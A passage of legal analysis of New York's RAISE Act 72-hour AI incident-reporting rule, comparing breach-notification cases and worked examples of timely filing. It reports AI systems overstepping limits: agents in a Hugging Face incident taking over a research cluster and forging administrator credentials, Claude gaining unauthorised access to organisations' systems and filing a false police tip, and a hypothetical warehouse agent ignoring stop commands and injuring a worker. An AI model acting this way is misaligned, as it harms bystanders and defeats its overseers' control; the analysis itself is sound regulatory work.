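The 24-hour duty to warn an appropriate authority about an imminent danger begins when the developer "discovers" that an incident poses such a risk. "Discovers" is another term the Act does not define. A developer could owe this warning before its committee has met. If it told the police that a critical safety incident was about to kill someone, it would struggle to persuade DIGIT that it had no reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

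### What the developer must have learned

A reasonable belief has to cover the whole definition of a critical safety incident, including any harm the definition requires. If a developer learns in January that someone stole its model's weights, and in March that the thief's use of the model injured a person, the clock starts in March.

The reasonable-belief trigger may be less strict in practice than it looks. A developer's logs will often show what a model did, but seldom what happened to people outside the company. The developer may not learn of an injury until a hospital, a customer or a newspaper reports it.

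The Act also leaves open whose knowledge counts when it refers to the developer "learning" facts. Agency law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, so the clock could start when an engineer learns of an incident, even if the engineer never tells the legal department. The lack of communication between OpenAI's teams before the Hugging Face attack shows how easily this could happen. A company's knowledge could be even harder to determine when different employees know different facts. If one engineer knows that a model is out of control and a customer-service agent knows that someone is hurt, neither has grounds to believe that a reportable incident has occurred, but the company arguably does.

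### A worked example

Suppose a developer has lost control of an agent that has been sending commands to machinery in a customer's warehouse. At 18:00 on Tuesday 5 January 2027, the customer calls to report that the machinery has broken a worker's arm. The staff who take the call already know about the loss of control, so they now have grounds for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The developer's incident committee makes its determination at 12:00 on Friday 8 January.

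| Reading of section 1422 | Clock starts | Report due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The earlier trigger binds | Tuesday 5 January, 18:00 | Friday 8 January, 18:00 |
| The developer may wait for its determination | Friday 8 January, 12:00 | Monday 11 January, 12:00 |

The deadlines are 66 hours apart, the time the committee took to decide. If the earlier trigger applies, the developer has six hours after the meeting to file. It can meet the earlier deadline if someone has drafted the report in advance, but not if drafting starts only after the committee decides.

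The gap grows each day the committee delays. If it had met a week later, on Friday 15 January, a developer entitled to wait would have had until Monday 18 January, almost two weeks after the call. If the agent were still sending commands on Tuesday evening and could kill someone, the developer would also have to warn an appropriate authority by 18:00 on Wednesday, long before either deadline in the table.

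### Weekends and holidays

New York's General Construction Law has general rules for computing time in statutes. One of them, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Construction Law Section 25-A*, lets a person act on the next business day if a period "computed from a certain day" ends on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday.

This changes neither deadline in the table. The rule applies only when a period ends on one of those days, so a weekend in the middle doesn't extend it. The later deadline, Monday 11 January 2027, is not a public holiday. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Construction Law Section 24* lists two holidays in January: New Year's Day and Martin Luther King Jr. Day, which falls on the third Monday, 18 January in 2027.

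If the customer had called a day later, the 72 hours would have ended at 18:00 on Saturday 9 January. A 48-hour extension would give the developer until 18:00 on Monday. It is unclear whether section 25-a allows this, because a 72-hour period runs from a moment, not from "a certain day". But the section also covers a period that "ends at a specified hour", and moves it to the same hour on the next business day. A developer would argue that a period ending 72 hours after a phone call qualifies. The state could reply that the phrase is meant for deadlines such as 5 p.m. on the tenth day.

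The state probably has the better argument. The Legislature can say so expressly when it wants weekends to extend a period counted in hours. Section 180.80 of the Criminal Procedure Law, for instance, lets the state hold someone on a felony complaint without a hearing for up to 120 hours, or 144 if a weekend or holiday intervenes. Section 1422 has no such provision. A general rule that weekends extend periods counted in hours would also have an absurd result for the emergency duty, because a developer that discovered on Friday evening that its model might soon kill someone could wait until Monday evening to warn the police.

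Another rule might give the developer a few more hours. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Construction Law Section 20* excludes the day of an event when computing "any specified period of time" from it. If this applied to hours, the clock in the example would start at midnight on Tuesday and stop at midnight on Friday, six hours after the strict deadline. But that would turn 72 hours into three calendar days, and the Legislature presumably chose hours for a reason. A developer whose deadline falls on a Saturday evening should file by then.

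### Companies that do not look

A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident does not hurry a company that has not noticed one. Perry Johnson & Associates, a Nevada medical transcription company, is a recent example. *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports that hackers entered the company's systems in March 2023 using an employee's credentials. The company's software recorded their activity, but nobody had configured it to alert the security team. The hackers collected passwords and copied unencrypted patient files for two months.

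The company learned of the breach on 2 May 2023, when the hackers contacted it and demanded payment, according to IntelFusions' *Medical data breach hit 13.3M, states settle for $300K* (2026). It began telling its clients in July. The clients notified patients between 31 October 2023 and 8 February 2024, 182 to 282 days after the hackers' message. The breach affected 13.3 million people, including 4.2 million New Yorkers.

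New York, Connecticut, Michigan and New Jersey announced a settlement on 6 November 2026. *Company that failed to protect medical data agrees to $300,000 penalty* (Ledda, 2026) explains that the company and its affiliates will pay $300,000, and another $9.7 million if they fail to carry out the required reforms. New York's Attorney General found that the notices were unreasonably delayed. According to IntelFusions, that finding concerned the slow notices after the hackers made contact. The silent software was listed instead among the company's security failures, and the settlement requires monitoring that automatically alerts security staff.

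Under section 899-aa, a log entry that no employee has seen should not count as a discovery, because that is not what the word normally means. The federal rule on health data breaches is stricter and treats a breach as discovered on the day when reasonable diligence would have revealed it. Neither section 899-aa nor section 1422 has such a clause. New York instead penalises slow detection of breaches through section 899-bb of the same law, which requires businesses to maintain reasonable safeguards for private information and lists the detection of attacks among suitable measures.

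The Perry Johnson companies also failed to look for more victims after they learned of the breach. IntelFusions reports that the hackers reached files in shared network storage containing personal and health information, and that the companies never reviewed those files. Some patients may therefore never have received a notice. An AI developer could similarly confirm that its model had broken into a customer's systems but not ask the customer whether anyone was hurt. Courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them, but the Attorney General would have to show that the developer avoided them deliberately.

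### Slow detection at AI developers

AI developers can also take a long time to learn what their models have done. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a website for the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

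The tip was not a critical safety incident. It injured nobody, it was far below the scale of a catastrophe, and any deception targeted the police, not Anthropic. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic grouped it with other cases that had "minimal real-world impact" and said it had notified every government agency involved. But the police complained that Anthropic had not informed them for months, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026).

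The 81-day delay included both the time Anthropic took to detect the tip and the time it took to report it. The distinction hardly mattered to the police, but a 72-hour rule limits only the time after detection. A developer that took eleven weeks to find a reportable incident and two days to report it would therefore meet the deadline.

The result would have been the same for the attack on Hugging Face if it had been reportable, because OpenAI disclosed its part within 72 hours of the alarm from its monitoring, though more than a week after the attack began.

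A company can discover incidents late even when it searches for them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The review missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling records for the outside evaluator METR. These revealed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

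A developer that runs a search like this may start deadlines it would never have faced had it left the transcripts unread. This gives developers an awkward incentive not to search, though starting the clock at the event itself would be unfair. A reasonable-diligence clause like the one in the federal health rule would be a sensible compromise, but it would probably require an amendment, since "learning facts" most naturally means actual knowledge. In the meantime, the Attorney General could reduce the problem by being lenient with developers that discover incidents late through their own searches and then report them promptly.

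The Act offers one way to penalise slow detection, because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer promises in its framework that staff will review every serious alert within a day, but leaves such alerts unread for a month, it has broken the Act even if it reports within 72 hours of reading them.

If a large developer describes its monitoring only in general terms, the Attorney General has little to enforce, and smaller developers do not have to publish a framework. New York's data security law requires reasonable safeguards regardless of what a business has promised its customers, but the RAISE Act does not similarly require developers to monitor for incidents.

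## Which reasons for delay New York accepts

Section 899-aa used to allow late notice for two reasons: the needs of law enforcement, and the time a business needed to determine a breach's scope and restore its systems. New York removed the second reason in December 2024. The RAISE Act has no exceptions to its 72-hour deadline for developers to report incidents, not even for these two reasons.

### The exceptions in section 899-aa

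The marked-up amendment from the New York State Legislature shows the old wording alongside the new.

| | Until December 2024 | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General standard | "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay" | The same |
| Limit in days | None | "within thirty days after the breach has been discovered" |
| Law enforcement | "consistent with the legitimate needs of law enforcement" | "except for the legitimate needs of law enforcement" |
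| Investigation and repair | "any measures necessary to determine the scope of the breach" and to "restore the integrity of the system" | Deleted |

Under the law enforcement exception, a business may delay notice only if a law enforcement agency determines that notice "impedes a criminal investigation", according to the New York State Senate's text of the section. The business must send the notice once the agency determines that it would no longer compromise the investigation. The exception has no maximum length, so a long investigation could lawfully delay notice well past the thirtieth day.

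Under the deleted exception, the business itself judged how long it needed. Three months after a breach, it could tell the Attorney General that its consultants were still matching stolen files to customers. To prove a violation, the Attorney General had to show that some of this work was unnecessary or done too slowly, even though the business would usually understand the work far better than the state did.

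Suppose a retailer discovers a breach on 4 January 2027, and its consultants expect to finish the list of victims in mid-March. Under the old wording, the retailer could have waited for the list if it could defend the work as necessary. Now it must write by 3 February to every New Yorker whose data it reasonably believes the intruder reached, even if some of that data turns out to be safe. If the consultants find a victim in March whom nobody had reason to suspect earlier, then on a literal reading the limit has expired for her too, because it runs from the discovery of the breach. A court would be unlikely to penalise the retailer if it wrote to her at once, because the section's civil penalty requires a knowing or reckless violation.

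The National Law Review describes the amendment as eliminating the flexibility businesses had over timing. That is slightly overstated, because an unfinished investigation can still justify a notice on day twenty, though not on day forty. For example, a business that spends two weeks working out whom to warn has a sensible explanation for the delay.

### CoPilot and the FBI

The clearest New York case on the law enforcement exception involves CoPilot Provider Support Services, whose website helps doctors check whether a patient's insurance covers certain drugs. *NYS settles with CoPilot Provider Services over delayed breach notification* (Dissent, 2017) reproduces Attorney General Schneiderman's announcement of the company's settlement with the state. On 26 October 2015, an intruder entered the site through its administration interface and downloaded the records of 221,178 patients, including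 25,561 New Yorkers. The records of 11,372 of the New Yorkers included Social Security numbers.

CoPilot learned of the breach on 23 December 2015, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Tick Tock Tick Tock, When a Breach Occurs, You're on the Clock!* (2017). According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Healthcare Services and IT Provider Resolves Data Breach* (2019), the warning came in e-mails that a former employee began sending the company that December, which claimed that its databases could be found and downloaded from the internet.

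In mid-February 2016 the FBI opened an investigation at CoPilot's request. It focused on a former employee the company believed was the intruder. CoPilot began notifying patients in New York on 18 January 2017, 392 days after it learned of the breach. The company blamed the delay on the FBI's investigation.

Schneiderman rejected that explanation because the FBI had never determined that notifying patients would compromise its investigation and had never told CoPilot to wait. According to the announcement, a company "cannot presume delayed notification is warranted" just because an agency is investigating. Even a request to wait would not have explained the whole delay, because the FBI opened its investigation almost eight weeks after CoPilot learned of the breach.

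CoPilot paid $130,000 and agreed to train its staff in their notification duties. It also agreed to delay any future notice only if an authorised official investigating the incident for criminal prosecution explicitly directs it in writing to wait because notice would impede the investigation. CoPilot must then ask for a date when it can notify consumers. If the official gives none, it must stay in contact with the agency until it gets approval.

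These conditions go further than the statute, which does not require a written direction or require a company to ask when the delay will end. They bind only CoPilot, but they are good evidence of what the Attorney General would want from other companies that rely on the exception. Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to clarify and document whether an investigating agency has asked them to delay notice.

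The CoPilot case is particularly useful for judging which excuses New York accepts because Schneiderman based the violation on late notice alone. In Massachusetts, where nearly 1,900 residents were affected, the company paid another $120,000 in 2019 over the same delay.

### National Amusements and Wojeski

National Amusements, the cinema operator that then controlled Paramount, detected suspicious activity on its network on 15 December 2022. Hackers had had access to its files since 13 December. The Record's *Entertainment giant National Amusements says more than 82,000 affected by cyberattack* (2023) reports that the breach affected 82,128 people and that the company did not respond when asked why it had taken a year to tell them. The company's letters to victims said it had moved to investigate, assess the security of its systems and identify the affected data, which are very nearly the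 activities the old exception covered.

But National Amusements told regulators in Maine that its investigation had finished on 23 August 2023, 251 days after it detected the activity. New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, found that the company delayed telling employees for more than a year, so it waited at least another 114 days after the investigation ended. Even under the old wording, the company could not easily have justified that further wait by the need to determine the breach's scope, though the state would have found the first 251 days harder to challenge.

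The company paid $250,000, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Movie Theater Data Breach Leads to Settlement and Class Action Lawsuits* (2024). James also found that it lacked strong data security, which left it vulnerable to the breach. The exposed information included Social Security numbers, passport numbers and financial account details. The payment covered both failings, so the amount due to the delay alone is unclear.

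Wojeski & Co., an accounting firm in Albany, was late with notices about two breaches. Accounting Today's *CPA firm settles with NY AG over data breaches* reports that on 28 July 2023 employees found that a ransomware attack, which probably began with a phishing e-mail, had locked them out of files. This breach affected 5,881 people. The firm hired another company to help investigate. On 31 May 2024 the firm learned that someone at that company had improperly accessed customer data in the files sent for review, exposing the information of 351 people.

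Wojeski told its clients about both breaches in November 2024, more than fifteen months after it learned of the first and at least five months after it learned of the second. Accounting Today gives no reason for the delay, and the firm did not immediately respond to its request for comment. Wojeski would have had difficulty arguing that it needed time to investigate, because the investigation caused the second breach and increased the number of people the firm had to notify.

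Wojeski agreed in October 2025 to pay $60,000. The firm had also left customers' Social Security numbers unencrypted in parts of its network. The settlement requires encryption, limits on employees' access to data, and an incident response plan that ensures timely notice. Wojeski must also keep an inventory of where it stores personal data. The inventory should help it identify the people affected by a future breach faster, which matters more now that the law gives no extra time to do this.

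### Has New York ever accepted a delay?

There is no known published case in which New York's Attorney General accepted a company's reason for a late breach notice. This is weaker evidence of strictness than it may seem. A company with a proper determination from the FBI has complied with section 899-aa, so the office has nothing to settle and usually nothing to announce. The office can also close an inquiry without publishing its reasons. Published settlements therefore mostly involve poor excuses.

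These cases also involve very long delays. The Attorney General rejected CoPilot's unsupported reference to an investigation as a reason for a thirteen-month delay, and penalised National Amusements and Wojeski after delays of more than a year. An AI developer that reported four days late because it was trying to stop an attack would have a much more sympathetic case. The breach cases are therefore better evidence of how the office tests a reason than of how much delay it would tolerate.

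### The RAISE Act has no exception for delay

The 72-hour deadline in section 1422 of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no exception for a criminal investigation, national security or unfinished fact-finding. The Act's "Exceptions" section covers only academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities, the Empire AI consortium and a related institute.

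The omission looks deliberate, because lawmakers addressed several of these concerns elsewhere in the Act. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect national security, public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets. DIGIT may consider the same risks when deciding whether to pass a report to another agency, and it must leave information that would compromise those interests out of its yearly report. But the Act gives developers no right to withhold the initial report from the state.

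A developer could not use the law enforcement exception in section 899-aa to delay a RAISE Act report either, because that exception applies only to "the notification required by this section". The RAISE Act's duties also apply in addition to those under other laws. If one event triggered both laws, a valid FBI request could delay the letters to customers, but the report to DIGIT would still be due within 72 hours.

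A valid federal court order or secrecy law that prohibited a developer from reporting an incident would still override the state deadline, but an informal request from a federal agent would not.

A reason for delay that does not qualify as an exception could still affect enforcement. The Attorney General "may" sue but need not, and the Act ties the amount of a civil penalty to the severity of the violation. A developer with a good reason for delay could therefore ask for leniency. Its argument would be stronger if a confidential report to DIGIT would have caused the harm the developer was trying to prevent.

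#### The model is still out of control

A developer trying to contain a model has two plausible reasons to delay its report. Its best engineers are busy, and news of the incident could reveal a weakness that others might exploit before the developer fixes it.

Neither is a strong reason to delay a report to DIGIT. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A lawyer could write this after a brief conversation with the engineers. The report is exempt from New York's public records law, so filing it does not make the weakness public.

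Waiting until the model is contained would also defeat much of the report's purpose. In the bill's findings, the Legislature calls timely reporting essential so that authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". An uncontained model is an ongoing risk, and DIGIT may be able to alert agencies that the developer has not thought to call. In the warehouse example, the critical safety incident has occurred once the agent breaks the worker's arm, so the developer gets no extra time if the agent is still sending commands.

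Reporting is riskier if the model has reached the developer's own network, because it might read a draft report and learn how the company planned to stop it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, took over one of OpenAI's research clusters and forged administrator credentials. But the developer could prepare the report on a separate computer, or phone DIGIT first and ask how to file safely. The danger comes from how the company sends the report, so it does not justify waiting until the model is contained.

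DIGIT could still leak the information or be breached itself. The Act requires the office to take reasonable precautions to protect reports related to internal use, but that provision appears among the rules on quarterly risk summaries, and it is less certain to apply to incident reports. A developer could reasonably leave out the technical details of an unrepaired weakness, because the Act requires only a "short and plain statement".

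Wider sharing would increase this risk. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing financial-regulatory platform. That could help other states respond to a model operating across their borders. However, the RAISE Act exempts reports only from New York's public records law, which does not govern what another state's agency must release. Before DIGIT sends a report about a model that is still out of control, it should settle whether the receiving agency could be required to release it.

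#### The FBI asks for silence

Investigators usually want silence so that a suspect does not destroy evidence or flee. This is a real concern in a data breach, because a letter to 200,000 patients is in effect a public announcement, and the suspect may even receive a copy.

A report to DIGIT goes to one government office, so it would not normally alert a suspect. An FBI agent who asks a company not to discuss an investigation may be thinking only of customers and journalists, and may never have heard of DIGIT. The developer should therefore ask the FBI whether its request covers confidential reports to state regulators. If the FBI has no objection, the developer can file on time, mention the investigation, and ask DIGIT to speak to the FBI before passing the report on.

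The harder case is a request that expressly includes DIGIT. Suppose someone steals a model's weights and uses the model to injure a person, and the FBI suspects a foreign intelligence service. The FBI might reasonably want as few people as possible to know what it has found. Under the Act, DIGIT may choose to send reports to other governmental entities, and neither the developer nor the FBI has a veto. Even a confidential report could therefore cause some of the harm the FBI wants to prevent, particularly if it describes the evidence against the suspect.

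The developer could reduce that harm by reporting the theft and injury but leaving out what investigators had learned about the thief. The Act's list of required contents does not include a suspect's name. If the FBI objected even to this report, the developer's state duty would conflict with a federal request, and the Act does not give the request priority.

The best argument for an exception is that the breach law has one broad enough to delay notice to the state as well as to residents. New York has therefore accepted that an investigation may sometimes justify delaying notice to its own officials. But lawmakers did not include that exception in the RAISE Act, where it is less needed because the report goes only to the state. If they added one, they could sensibly follow the CoPilot conditions and require a written direction that explains why even a confidential report would impede the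 investigation. Until then, a written request would not excuse a late report, but it would support a plea for leniency much better than a company's recollection of a phone call.

A developer that calls the FBI itself, as CoPilot did, still has to report to DIGIT, though the call may satisfy the 24-hour duty to warn of an imminent danger.

#### Staff disagree about the facts

Unlike the other two reasons, disagreement inside the company can affect whether the 72-hour clock has started. But the reasonable-belief trigger depends on the facts, and staff do not have to agree. If a model's logs and a hospital record both indicate that a loss of control caused an injury, one manager's doubts do not make the belief unreasonable.

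Once the clock has started, the usual argument for waiting is that a mistaken report could cause needless alarm and damage the company. A breach letter can do that, because its recipients may needlessly cancel cards or worry about identity theft. But a report to DIGIT doesn't go to the public or the company's customers. If it proves wrong, the main harm is that DIGIT wastes some time, and the developer may file an amended report.

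The developer's lawyers may still worry about putting a disputed account in writing. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A report that describes the disagreement honestly should therefore be safer than one that adopts the most reassuring version of events. The Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, so a developer does not concede legal blame by reporting an incident.

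A developer still faces some legal risk when its report is confidential. If DIGIT passes the report to the Attorney General, that office could use it as evidence of another violation. An injured person's lawyers could also ask a court to order the developer to produce its copy, and an exemption from public records requests would not necessarily prevent this. A company might understandably word its report carefully because of these risks, but section 899-aa has never allowed a business to delay notice to protect itself from legal consequences.

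The breach law also no longer lets a business go past its deadline to establish the facts. New York removed that excuse only a year before Governor Hochul signed the first RAISE bill, so it would be odd to read it into the newer law, which has a much shorter deadline and a confidential recipient.

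## Filing within 72 hours on incomplete facts

A developer that must file before its investigation ends will usually have to leave gaps in its first report. The RAISE Act requires little information and allows later corrections, so these gaps need not make the report late. The greater danger is that the developer fills them with guesses that turn out to be wrong.

### What the report must contain

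The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lists four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

Some incidents have more than one possible date. The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days, and a thief could steal a model's weights in January and use them to hurt someone in March. The section does not specify which date counts, so a developer should give each date and explain what happened on it.

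To give the reasons, a developer has to say which definition of a critical safety incident the event meets, and how. One sentence is enough if the developer lost control of a model and it injured someone. Deception is harder to report, because the developer must explain why the model's behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and its staff may still disagree about that on the third day.

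The short statement need not name the model, count the injured, explain the cause or describe the developer's response. A developer should still include whatever it knows about these, because otherwise DIGIT cannot tell whether anyone is still in danger.

The question about internal use matters because, as Narayan explains, developers often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A serious failure may therefore involve a model that no outsider knows about, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

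A developer may know much less about an incident if someone else has modified its model, which can happen when the developer publishes the weights. Governor Hochul's signing memorandum of December 2025, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, would have let the developer describe the limits of its knowledge then. The final section 1422 has no such clause, but a developer can still explain in its short statement that it does not control the modified model and has not seen that model's logs.

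Strictly, the four items describe the reporting system that DIGIT must set up, which members of the public can also use. DIGIT could probably ask for more on its form, and it should ask when the developer learned of the incident. If DIGIT receives a report on 20 March of an incident on 1 March, the report could be sixteen days late, or it could be on time because the developer learned of the injury only on 18 March.

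### Amendments, emergency warnings and federal reports

A developer that discovers more after filing "may file an amended report". The section does not require an amendment or set a deadline for one. Unless DIGIT makes a rule that requires more, a company could send four sentences with little detail on the third day and nothing afterwards. If the investigation uncovers a second critical safety incident, that incident has its own 72-hour deadline, so the developer cannot report it as an amendment to the first report.

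The 24-hour warning about an imminent risk of death or serious injury is separate from the report to DIGIT, and the developer has to send it to an authority that suits the nature of the incident. If a model is helping someone prepare a poison, that could be the police or a health department, but it would rarely be DIGIT, an office inside a financial regulator. The section prescribes no form for the warning, so a phone call should be enough. The developer should note whom it called and when, and repeat the warning in its report to DIGIT.

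A federal standard could replace the state filing, but DIGIT must first adopt a regulation that designates one. As of early December 2026, there is no known designation. The standard must match or exceed New York's reporting rules and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. If it stops meeting these conditions, DIGIT must revoke the designation.

The nearest existing federal law is probably the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which also sets a 72-hour limit that runs from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But it covers cyberattacks on organisations that run critical infrastructure, and would not require a report when an out-of-control model injures a warehouse worker. It is therefore a poor substitute for section 1422, and developers should plan to file with New York for now.

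### The rule against false statements

A developer that files early must also comply with section 1421(4), reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its published framework. Neither ban applies to a good-faith statement that was "reasonable under the circumstances".

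These bans cover more than public statements, so they probably apply to a confidential report, but only to parts of it. A claim that a model that escaped the developer's control poses no further danger is probably a statement about catastrophic risk, but an incorrect time for a warehouse accident probably is not. A large developer's claim that it followed its framework throughout is clearly a statement about its compliance.

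To qualify for the exemption, a developer must act reasonably as well as in good faith. A manager who sincerely believes that engineers have contained a model, but has not asked them, acts in good faith but not reasonably. Judgments of what is reasonable should take the deadline into account, since nobody could expect a developer to search every customer's logs in three days. But it is fair to expect the developer not to imply in its report that it has searched them all.

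For example, "We have checked the logs of three of our forty customers and found no other case" will remain true whatever the other logs contain. It also gives DIGIT more information than "the fault affected only one customer", which may prove false within a week.

The Act gives more protection to a mistaken report than to a late one. Its good-faith exemption covers only false statements, and section 1422 has no equivalent for lateness. A developer can therefore rely on the exemption if it makes an honest and reasonable error on the third day, but not if it misses the deadline and files a flawless report on the tenth.

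The Act does not expressly require a developer to correct a statement that was reasonable when made. But once the developer learns that the statement is wrong, it cannot repeat it in good faith. It should also correct the statement promptly because DIGIT may be relying on it, for instance by telling another agency that the danger is over.

### A first report and an amended report

The warehouse example, in which an out-of-control agent caused a worker's broken arm, can illustrate how to write the initial and amended reports. On the stricter reading, the initial report is due by 18:00 on Friday 8 January 2027. In this example, the developer files it on Thursday 7 January and amends it on Wednesday 20 January.

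| | First report, 7 January | Amended report, 20 January |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | The injury happened on 5 January. We learned of it at 18:00 that day. | The injury happened on 5 January. We lost control of the agent on 4 January. |
| Why it qualifies | Loss of control of a frontier model, causing bodily injury. | No change. |
| Known facts | The agent kept sending commands after we and the customer told it to stop. The machinery broke a worker's arm. We revoked the agent's access at 21:10 on 5 January. | The agent first ignored an instruction at 22:40 on 4 January. An agent at a second customer's warehouse also ignored instructions, but nobody there was hurt. We have revoked its access too. |
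| Estimates | We probably lost control on the afternoon of 5 January. This estimate rests on incomplete logs. | Our earlier estimate was wrong because one server's logs were missing. We now have them. |
| Unknowns | Why the agent ignored instructions. Whether other customers are affected: we have checked three of forty. | Why the agents ignored instructions. We have now checked all forty customers and expect test results by 5 February. |
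| Internal use | No. A customer was using the model. | No change. |

The first report puts the loss of control a day too late, but it is not misleading, because the developer labelled the time as an estimate and gave its basis. The developer identifies the error in the amended report, so DIGIT does not have to compare the two versions to find it.

The failure at the second warehouse would not be reportable by itself, because it injured nobody. The developer includes it because it may help explain the first failure. If the agent there had also injured someone, the developer would have had to file a new report within 72 hours of learning about it.

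### New York's experience with Part 500

DFS has had its own 72-hour rule since 2017, when its Part 500 cybersecurity regulation took effect. The current version, in NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), requires banks, insurers and other covered entities to notify DFS "as promptly as possible" and no later than 72 hours after determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred at the company itself, an affiliate or an outside service provider. An incident counts if the company must report it to another government body, if it is reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of the company's normal operations, or if it puts ransomware on a material part of the company's systems.

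The company files electronically, using a form on the DFS website. It must then promptly provide any information DFS asks for, and it has a "continuing obligation" to send material changes and new information. This is the main difference from section 1422, under which amendments are optional.

The regulation also splits the report of a ransom payment into two stages, so DFS learns of the payment quickly and the company doesn't have to rush its explanation. The company must tell DFS within 24 hours of paying. It then has 30 days from that date to explain in writing why it paid, what alternatives it considered and how it checked that the payment was legal.

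In at least four settlements, DFS has included a late or missing notice among a company's violations.

| Company | Year and penalty | When the company knew | When DFS learned | Other violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residential Mortgage Services | 2021, $1.5 million | The breach happened in March 2019 | July 2020, about 16 months later, through its own examination | No proper investigation, missed notices under other states' laws, no risk assessment |
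| Carnival | 2022, $5 million | May 2019 | April 2020, about 11 months later | Missing login safeguards, inadequate training, improper certifications of compliance |
| Healthplex | 2025, $2 million | November 2021 | April 2022, more than four months later | Missing login safeguards, no policy for disposing of old data, improper certifications |
| Delta Dental | 2026, $2.25 million | 6 July 2023 | 15 December 2023, 162 days later | Poor control of data retention, inadequate incident response plan |

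#### Waiting for the investigation

The Delta Dental case is the most useful for an AI developer because the company waited for a forensic review before notifying DFS, as many developers will want to do. According to WilmerHale's *Incident Response and Data Retention Protocols at Center of NYDFS Enforcement Action* (2026), the dental insurer found malicious code on its file transfer system on 1 June 2023 and evidence of stolen files on 6 July. The review ended on 27 November and found that hackers had taken about 60,000 files. The company notified DFS eighteen days later.

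DFS found Delta Dental's notice late. The notice would have missed the deadline even if the 72 hours had started when the review ended, so the case does not establish exactly when the company made its determination. WilmerHale still concludes that companies should notify DFS promptly, even while a forensic investigation continues. Willkie (2026) reports that DFS acknowledged that the company investigated promptly, but this evidently did not excuse the late notice.

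Residential Mortgage Services investigated too little. After an intruder got into an employee's e-mail account, the company blocked the intruder's internet address but did not check whether the inbox held customers' private data, as Goodwin's *NYDFS Consent Order Signals Regulator's Growing Focus On Financial Institutions' Incident Response* (2021) explains. The inbox did hold such data. DFS discovered the breach during a routine examination, according to Willkie's *New York State Department of Financial Services imposes $1.5 million penalty* (2021). DFS penalised the company for failing to report the breach, even though the company had apparently never determined that it was reportable.

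Both cases weaken the argument that a developer may wait for its own determination under section 1422. Under Part 500, the clock starts only when a company makes a determination, yet DFS did not accept months of delay for forensic work or a failure to ask the obvious question. The comparison is limited because the companies settled and the Attorney General, not DFS, will enforce the RAISE Act. But DIGIT is part of DFS and may well share its view of what counts as prompt reporting.

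Two of the companies had also failed to plan for the deadline. Clifford Chance's *NYDFS Penalizes Cruise Ship Operator for Failing to Prevent and Timely Report* (2022) explains that Carnival, which sold insurance as well as cruises, had an incident response plan that did not mention the DFS notice rule. DFS attributed the company's late report to this omission. It also criticised Delta Dental's plan for giving too little guidance on reporting to regulators. An AI developer can easily avoid this mistake by naming DIGIT in its plan, along with the deadline and the person who will write the report.

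#### How much did lateness cost?

DFS set one sum for all the violations in each settlement, so there is no reliable way to calculate how much of it was for lateness. Debevoise (2021) lists four main violations for Residential Mortgage Services, and only one was the failure to notify DFS. Data Protection Report (2025) also lists four for Healthplex. Dividing each penalty by four would mean assuming that DFS considered an unreported breach exactly as serious as a missing risk assessment.

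The penalties do not rise with the length of the delay either. DFS waited longest to learn of the breach at Residential Mortgage Services, which paid the least. Carnival paid the most, but it had suffered four incidents and had wrongly certified its compliance for three years. *You've Got Mail* (Charfoos, Reed et al., 2025) describes how a phishing e-mail at Healthplex exposed an inbox with more than 100,000 messages, accumulated over twenty years. That failure alone could explain much of the company's penalty.

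Reporting was more central to the Delta Dental case. Apart from data retention, the violations WilmerHale describes were the late notice and a response plan that did not properly cover notices to regulators. The case is therefore the best evidence that late reporting can add substantially to a penalty, though it gives no separate figure for the late notice. Citing Carnival's $5 million as the penalty for a late report is an exaggeration.

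### Deadlines in other jurisdictions

| Law | Deadline for reporting | What starts the clock | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one did | DIGIT |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| The EU's AI Act | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that follow the code of practice | Under the code, becoming aware of the model's involvement | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

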